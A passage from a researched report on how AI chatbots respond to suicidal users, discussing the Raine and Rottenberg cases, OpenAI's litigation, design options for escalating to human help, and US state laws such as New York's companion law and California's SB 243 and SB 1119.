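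OpenAI denies responsibility. In its answer to the court, summarised in MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025), it says that ChatGPT directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, and that he told ChatGPT he had repeatedly reached out to people in his life. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, OpenAI also attributes the harm at least partly to his "misuse" of the product and points out that its terms of use forbid asking for advice about self-harm. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI argues that the complaint quoted his chats selectively. It gave the court the transcripts under seal, though the family later chose to keep only some of them confidential.

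The terms-of-use argument may matter legally, but it is a poor defence of a crisis safeguard. Such a safeguard exists for people who are thinking about suicide, and OpenAI had been training its models to handle their requests since early 2023.

No court appears to have ruled on whether OpenAI is liable. The San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), which is purely procedural, joined the Raine case with 11 others over the Raines' objection and paused them all until a coordinating judge took over. *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reports that OpenAI faced about two dozen such suits by July, that lawyers expected 50 or more, and that the litigation could last for years.

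State governments have since sued OpenAI too. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes separate but coordinated suits that eight state attorneys general announced on 14 October, after Florida had sued in June. The eight mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming without good grounds that its products were safe. Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, has faced similar suits since 2024. In the first, the judge let most of the family's claims proceed and rejected the company's free-speech defence.

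### Sophie Rottenberg

Sophie Rottenberg was 29 and had worked as a public health policy analyst in Washington. In the autumn of 2024, while looking for a new job, she told her parents she was anxious and sleeping poorly, and by Thanksgiving she was calling it depression. She moved in with them in Ithaca, New York, and saw a therapist. She died by suicide in early February 2025.

Her parents, best friend and therapist hadn't known she was suicidal. Months later the friend looked through her laptop and found nearly 1,800 pages of conversation with ChatGPT, which she had been using as a therapist called Harry. ChatGPT had recommended that she contact 988, but NPR could not establish whether she did. Neither ChatGPT nor OpenAI was required to tell anyone what she had written.

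Her parents decided not to sue. Her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, has instead written about the case and pressed AI companies to change their products. Reiley believes the chatbot kept her daughter from opening up to other people.

### What the deaths can't show about cause

Reiley could be right, but the transcripts can't show whether Sophie would have told her therapist, or anyone, if she hadn't had a chatbot. People often conceal suicidal thoughts from clinicians. Insel notes that roughly half of those who die by suicide are in treatment for a mental disorder, and that most deny any intent when asked.

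The number of deaths linked to ChatGPT doesn't show whether the chatbot contributed to them. At a suicide rate of 9 per 100,000 a year, roughly the world average, about 81,000 of its 900 million users would die by suicide every year even if it had no effect on anyone. Some would have discussed suicide with ChatGPT shortly before, because so many people use it.

None of this shows that ChatGPT is harmless. A product could contribute to many deaths that go unnoticed among all the others, or prevent deaths without anyone knowing. Cases also reach courts and newspapers only when someone finds the transcript and is troubled by it. To estimate the overall effect, researchers would need to compare similar people who did and didn't use a chatbot, or who used versions with different safeguards. A jury could still reasonably decide that a product contributed to one person's death, but its verdict wouldn't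 show how often that happens.

What a transcript can show is whether anyone followed a crisis protocol. On this narrower question, the two cases are much more informative.

### A pathway with no next step

Both deaths came before GPT-5 and before most of the safeguards in the first table. At that time, ChatGPT usually responded to suicidal intent by suggesting outside help, and OpenAI says it did so more than 100 times in Adam's case. That count suggests that the model often recognised the danger, which supports OpenAI's defence, but also that it kept repeating the same step after it had stopped working, if it ever had. A clinician following the C-SSRS pathway would have moved on to a consultation and safety precautions instead of giving the same phone number again.

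There is little evidence that displaying a crisis line works even once. Insel knows of only one study of whether users follow the suggestion, in which about a third said they would. Nobody checked how many did, and Insel thinks the number is probably far lower.

Detecting a risk of self-harm does not help if the system then does nothing. Hashe's *OpenAI admits ChatGPT safeguards fail during extended conversations*, a secondhand account, claims that the system flagged multiple messages for self-harm and still failed to intervene. That remains an allegation, but it fits the procedures OpenAI described in August 2025. When a user seemed to be planning to harm someone else, a small team reviewed the conversation and could refer an imminent threat to the police. OpenAI described no such review for users who might harm themselves.

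A rule layer could at least prevent endless repetition by counting. In outline:

```python
if shows_suicide_risk(message):        # a classifier judges
    show_crisis_line()
    recent_signals += 1                # resets after a set period

if recent_signals >= LIMIT:
    request_human_review()
```

The counter needs a time limit, or occasional false alarms would eventually send every heavy user to review. It also needs to carry over between conversations, since people like Sophie may write for months. A severe disclosure should go to review immediately, regardless of the count. The last line is the hard part, because it is useless unless a person is there to receive the request.

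### Whether a chatbot should tell someone

Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that people who intend to die need to reach a human trained to assess the risk and get them into care. She believes AI tools don't make that connection. The simplest way to force the connection would be for ChatGPT to automatically report suicidal users to the police, a relative or a crisis team.

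In 2025, OpenAI said it wasn't referring self-harm cases to law enforcement, out of respect for people's privacy and because conversations with ChatGPT are unusually private. It already reviewed threats to others, so this was a policy choice, not a technical limit. There is some logic to treating the two cases differently, because a third party at risk hasn't agreed to anything, whereas a user may have confided in ChatGPT expecting the conversation to stay private. But therapists also promise confidentiality, and they may break it to save a patient's life.

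False alarms are a serious practical objection for a service this large. Checking 1.35 million people a week, at ten minutes each, would take 225,000 hours, or full-time work for about 5,600 reviewers. If the detector wrongly flagged 0.5% of all other users, reviewers would have about 4.5 million more people to check. The harm from a mistake depends on who gets the report. A needless text to a friend is embarrassing, a needless police visit can be frightening or dangerous, and a message to a parent could make things worse for a teenager whose distress began at home.

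The third objection is that people would stop disclosing, and Sophie's case supports it. In Futurism's *Matter of Life and Death*, Reiley suggests that her daughter held back from her therapist partly because talking to a chatbot "had fewer consequences". If ChatGPT had been known to report users, Sophie might not have told it either. But what she told ChatGPT brought nobody to help her. Confidential conversations are worth protecting if they comfort people or lead them towards care. Nobody has measured how many users would stop disclosing, or how many of those who continued would get help in time.

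Trusted Contact avoids much of the dispute because the user agrees to it beforehand, a person checks each alert, and the transcript stays private. But it protects only people who sign up. Someone determined to hide their thoughts from everyone probably won't name a contact, and can remove one at any time. Adam's parents could have received an alert under the newer rules, but only if they had linked their account to his and the software had detected the danger. OpenAI could reach more people by asking every adult to consider naming a contact when they open an account, while most are well.

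Another option is to connect the user to help without reporting them. Insel recommends "warm handoffs", in which the chatbot connects the person directly to a crisis service or someone who can book an appointment. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was considering a network of licensed professionals whom people could contact through ChatGPT, and warned that this would take time. A handoff wouldn't help someone who refused it, but a person in crisis would have to do much less than if they were only given a phone number. A company could test this by offering some consenting users a direct connection and others the number alone, then counting how many in each group spoke to someone.

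## State laws that require a crisis protocol

OpenAI added most of ChatGPT's crisis safeguards voluntarily. Since November 2025, a growing number of American states have required companies to have a crisis protocol if they offer a companion chatbot, roughly one that can sustain a personal relationship with its user. The first of these laws, in New York and California, leave most of the clinical decisions to the companies.

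### Which chatbots New York and California cover

New York enacted its law in May 2025, and it took effect on 5 November (Mitrani, *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*). The bill's text (AGORA, *New York Senate Bill S3008C*, 2025) defines an AI companion as a system designed to simulate a sustained human relationship. To be covered, a system must do all three of these things: remember earlier conversations, ask unprompted questions about emotions and keep up a dialogue on personal matters.

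California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (California Legislature, 2025) has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers any system that gives human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", for example by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. This includes systems designed for something else, but the law exempts bots that people use only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. Many people also confide in ChatGPT, so SB 243 probably covers it. *California becomes first state to regulate AI companion chatbots* (Bellan, 2025) names OpenAI among the companies the law holds accountable. OpenAI would have a better argument for exemption in New York, which exempts systems designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical help.

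Some chatbots for people in distress probably fall outside both laws. For example, overit holds one 20-minute conversation about a breakup, so it doesn't sustain the kind of relationship that either definition describes.

| | New York | California (SB 243) |
|---|---|---|
| If a user expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm | Detect it and refer the user to a crisis service | Refer the user to a crisis service |
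| The protocol must also | Make reasonable efforts to address the danger | Prevent the chatbot from producing suicide or self-harm content |
| Reminders that the chatbot is an AI | All users, at the start and every three hours | Known minors, every three hours |
| Publication | None | Details of the protocol on the company's website |
| Reports to the state | None | Every year from 1 July 2027 |
| Enforcement | Attorney general; up to $15,000 a day | Injured people can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |

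### What the protocol has to do

Neither law requires the chatbot to ask a follow-up question, grade the risk or bring in a human. A fixed message that gives a crisis line, like HopeBot's, would satisfy the referral requirement in both states, as long as it appeared when it should.

New York's law requires only "reasonable efforts" at detection, so a company with a good detector has some defence if the detector misses a case. Mondaq's *California and New York Launch AI Companion Safety Laws* points out that the law doesn't explain what counts as an "expression" of self-harm or what is "reasonable". The law does define self-harm as including injury without intent to die, a point on which the trainees who wrote Lyu's rules disagreed.

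California's law requires the referral "if the user expresses suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm" and makes no allowance for reasonable effort. A court could treat every disclosure the chatbot misses as a violation. It could also decide that a company with a sensible protocol has complied, because the law mainly requires companies to maintain a protocol.

The annual reports to California's Office of Suicide Prevention must give the number of crisis referrals in the previous calendar year, so companies should already be counting their 2026 referrals. The reports must also describe each company's protocols for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts, and those that "prohibit a companion chatbot response about suicidal ideation". Read literally, that phrase would rule out the direct questions that begin the C-SSRS, although legislators probably meant replies that encourage suicide.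 A cautious company might therefore build a chatbot that displays a phone number and changes the subject.

The number of referrals will be hard to interpret. Suppose two companies each have 10,000 conversations, 100 of them risky. One uses a detector as accurate as Sword Health's layer was in its test. It makes 1,577 referrals and reaches 92 of the 100 risky conversations. The other uses a short keyword list that finds 40 and raises ten false alarms, so it makes 50 referrals. The state would see only the two totals, so it couldn't tell that the first company's is higher because of a better detector and more false alarms, not because more of its users are in danger.

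### Laws passed in 2026

MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) counts twelve states with such laws by June 2026, though it names only eleven, including New York and California. All of them require referrals to crisis services. Gluck's *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (2026) gives the dates for Washington's and Oregon's laws.

| State | Enacted | Notable features |
|---|---|---|
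| Washington (HB 2225) | Late March 2026 | Covers self-harm related to eating disorders; in force from 1 January 2027 |
| Oregon (SB 1546) | 31 March 2026 | Users can sue; in force from 1 January 2027 |
| Idaho, Nebraska | By spring 2026 | Three-hour reminders for minors only |
| Colorado, Georgia, Iowa | By June 2026 | Three-hour reminders for everyone; Georgia also covers eating disorders |
| Connecticut, Rhode Island | By June 2026 | Also cover users who may harm others |
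| California (SB 1119) | 10 September 2026 | Stronger protocol for children from 1 July 2027 |

Washington and Oregon require companies to publish annual reports on their own websites, according to Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026). Arizona's governor vetoed a similar bill in June.

California's second law, SB 1119, is named after Adam Raine. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), a company that finds a "credible and imminent threat" of suicide or self-harm by a child must do at least one of two things: notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, unless that would put the child at risk of serious harm, or give the child a direct connection to 988 or a similar helpline. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that companies will have to alert parents,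 but the text lets them choose the direct connection instead. If a company knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed, it must notify a parent where practicable.

This is much closer to an escalation pathway than SB 243 is, because it requires a stronger response to imminent danger than to other disclosures. The direct connection is also a form of the "warm handoff" that Insel recommends.

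SB 1119 also requires companies to complete a new risk assessment before releasing a chatbot or an update that materially changes how it works. Under a similar rule, Cass would have had to assess Tessa's risks before adding its generative feature. Companies that allow children to use their chatbots must also undergo independent audits. SB 243 doesn't require risk assessments or audits. ArcaMax reports that Common Sense Media, a child-safety group, withdrew its support for SB 243 over "industry-friendly exemptions".

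The new law may leave a temporary gap in protection. It deletes SB 243's three-hour reminders for minors, apparently from 1 January 2027, the usual starting date for California laws, but the replacement protections begin six months later.

### What counts as "evidence-based"

SB 243 devotes one sentence to how companies should identify suicidal users: "An operator shall use evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation." The law doesn't define "evidence-based methods," and Daily Journal's *SB 243 new safety rules for AI companion chatbots* notes that it offers no guidance on which methods are suitable.

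The sentence makes more sense if it applies to the detector that triggers crisis referrals, since the count of referrals in the annual reports depends on that detector. A company could argue that the sentence applies only to the reports, because it appears in the section on them and not in the one on crisis protocols. But the law limits the reports to a count of referrals and descriptions of protocols, neither of which measures suicidal ideation directly.

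Hanson interprets such clauses this way in *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots*, a 2026 analysis for the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, and doubts that companies can be confident of complying. Hanson knows of no scalable, highly accurate or universally validated way to predict suicide or self-harm outside strict clinical settings. Language analysis and short surveys sent during the day both depend on what people choose to reveal, and researchers disagree about which signals are most predictive. Language models also handle passive suicidal thoughts inconsistently. In one test, a model treated a vague remark about death as a philosophical question and offered no crisis resources.

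SB 243 requires companies to measure suicidal thoughts. Part of this objection is about predicting who will act on them, which the law does not require and which is much harder, as the item 9 studies showed. Clinicians already have validated ways to measure suicidal thoughts, including the C-SSRS.

Researchers validated the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale (C-SSRS) as a set of questions put to a person. A chatbot's classifier works from whatever the user writes, and a user who doesn't mention suicide in a conversation about work hasn't answered no to a direct question about it. A company therefore can't claim the C-SSRS's accuracy for a classifier just because its categories came from the scale. It would need to compare the classifier's results with clinical interviews of the same users.

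A keyword list with a hotline message might satisfy the referral clause when the user says something on the list, but the list is hard to call evidence-based unless someone has measured what it misses. A classifier with published error rates is easier to describe as evidence-based, especially if it was tested on real conversations. Error rates can change with the test messages. Verily's filter, for example, wrongly flagged a larger share of non-crisis messages from outside sources than from Verily's own data.

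The safest design would combine a classifier with direct questions:

```python
if classifier_flags(conversation):         # accuracy tested on real users
    show_crisis_line()                     # the referral SB 243 requires
    answers = ask_screening_questions()    # exact wording, from a stored list
    if high_risk(answers):
        connect_to_person()                # SB 243 doesn't require this
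```

Asking follow-up questions of users the classifier flags would measure suicidal thoughts in nearly the way researchers validated, though a typed exchange with software still differs from an interview. The answers would also show which of these users were in most danger. But the questions can't help someone the classifier misses. The text of SB 243 doesn't require them, and a tested classifier with a referral message is probably enough to comply. Connecticut's standard, "clinical best practices and expertise", gives more support to asking them.

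Privacy laws make the evidence harder to collect. Hanson points out that a guess about someone's mental state counts as protected health data in Washington and Connecticut. Removing names and other identifiers from records can also remove the context needed to train a detector. If users can withdraw consent, the people at greatest risk may be missing from the data. Companies therefore need clear permission to test detectors on real conversations, with strict limits on any other use of those conversations.

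### Restricting AI therapy itself

Other states regulate AI therapy directly. The law firm Dechert lists Nevada, Illinois and Tennessee among those that restrict AI from providing mental health services. Illinois's 2025 law, HB 1806, prohibits AI from conducting therapy or making therapeutic decisions on its own, but lets licensed professionals use it for tasks such as administration. Nevada's AB 406, from the same year, forbids companies from offering AI as a provider of professional mental health care.

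Utah's 2025 law is more permissive. It allows mental health chatbots but requires them to disclose that they are AI, and it limits how companies use people's data and advertise to them. Companies that file and follow a written safety policy can use it as a legal defence in some cases.

*Do no harm* (Hollister, 2026) gives the main argument for stricter control. Therapists need a licence, work to a recognised standard of care and answer to a board, whereas a chatbot has none of these checks and can change with a software update, as Tessa did.

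A restriction on products sold as therapy won't cover every chatbot that people use as a therapist. Sophie Rottenberg, for example, used ChatGPT. A strict ban could also keep patients from using a carefully tested product while they continue to confide in an untested one. Crisis-protocol laws are better suited to general chatbots, and a state could reasonably have both kinds of law.

California's SB 1119 requires companies to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from trying to diagnose or treat a child, unless they designed it for that purpose and it is subject to both federal medical-device regulation and the health privacy law HIPAA.

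The FDA, which regulates medical devices, had not authorised a generative AI device for mental health when its Digital Health Advisory Committee met on 6 November 2025. The committee considered a hypothetical prescription chatbot for adults with depression, along with riskier versions, such as one for children. Moen lists detecting suicidality among the subjects the committee addressed. The committee's advice doesn't bind the FDA, and it is unclear what the agency has done with it. A company in Woebot's position today would still want to know how accurate its risk detector had to be.

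### Enforcement and federal proposals

Neither New York's law nor SB 243 appears to have led to a published penalty or judgment by early December 2026. It is too early to assess compliance because California's first reports are not due until mid-2027 and several other laws are not yet in force.

States have taken companies to court without needing these laws. Kentucky, which isn't on MultiState's list, sued the maker of Character.AI on 8 January 2026, alleging that its chatbots led children to self-harm. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) calls this the first such case by a state. In June a coalition of states subpoenaed OpenAI, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Preemption Talks* (2026), four months before eight attorneys general announced their suits. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*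 (2026) reports that some companies have changed their policies and practices to prepare for investigations.

Many states require chatbots to remind users that they aren't human, and these reminders could help companies in such cases. According to Dechert, Character.AI's maker argues that users who are told an interaction is fictional can't reasonably claim to have relied on it. The required reminders may support a similar argument, even if they do little for someone in distress.

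The federal government could still override some state laws. President Trump warned states in December 2025 not to regulate AI, but ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were increasingly doing so six months later. In June 2026 the White House and Congress were discussing a deal to override some state AI laws in exchange for support for child-safety legislation. Tech Times reported that they had neither an agreement nor a bill.

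The same month, two members of the House of Representatives released a draft bill that would stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. States might still be able to enforce crisis-protocol laws under the bill, because those laws regulate the chatbots companies offer to the public, not how companies develop the underlying models. Congress does not appear to have passed any law overriding them.

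### Whether mandated protocols help

The best argument for these laws is that some developers would otherwise provide no crisis response. The Self-Attachment chatbot had no state for a crisis, and in DistressBench even the best model sometimes left out suitable resources. The minimum requirement is easy to meet, because ordinary code can reliably display a crisis line once a detector flags a possible crisis. A published protocol also lets outsiders test whether the chatbot follows it.

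A company can still meet the minimum without helping anyone, because the referral requirement doesn't depend on whether a referral works. If SB 243 had been in force when Adam Raine used ChatGPT, the repeated referrals that OpenAI describes would have raised its annual count, and the law wouldn't have required a different response after the first one. The content ChatGPT allegedly gave him might have broken another part of the law.

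The California State Assembly's analysis of SB 1119 records companies' complaints that the bill is burdensome, overlaps with SB 243 and imposes disproportionate costs on startups. These concerns are fair for audits and paperwork, but less so for a crisis line. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies have also tried to write rules that exempt some of their key products. An exemption for general assistants would exclude products that many people in distress already use.

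A more serious objection is that SB 243 encourages unnecessary referrals. A missed referral can lead to a lawsuit, but an unnecessary one carries no penalty. Companies therefore have a reason to lower their detection thresholds until even dark jokes and painful memories bring up a hotline message. Some users will ignore the message, and others may leave, as one of Tessa's users did. States could reduce this incentive by requiring companies to test their detectors on conversations that clinicians have labelled, and to publish the shares of real cases missed and safe conversations interrupted.
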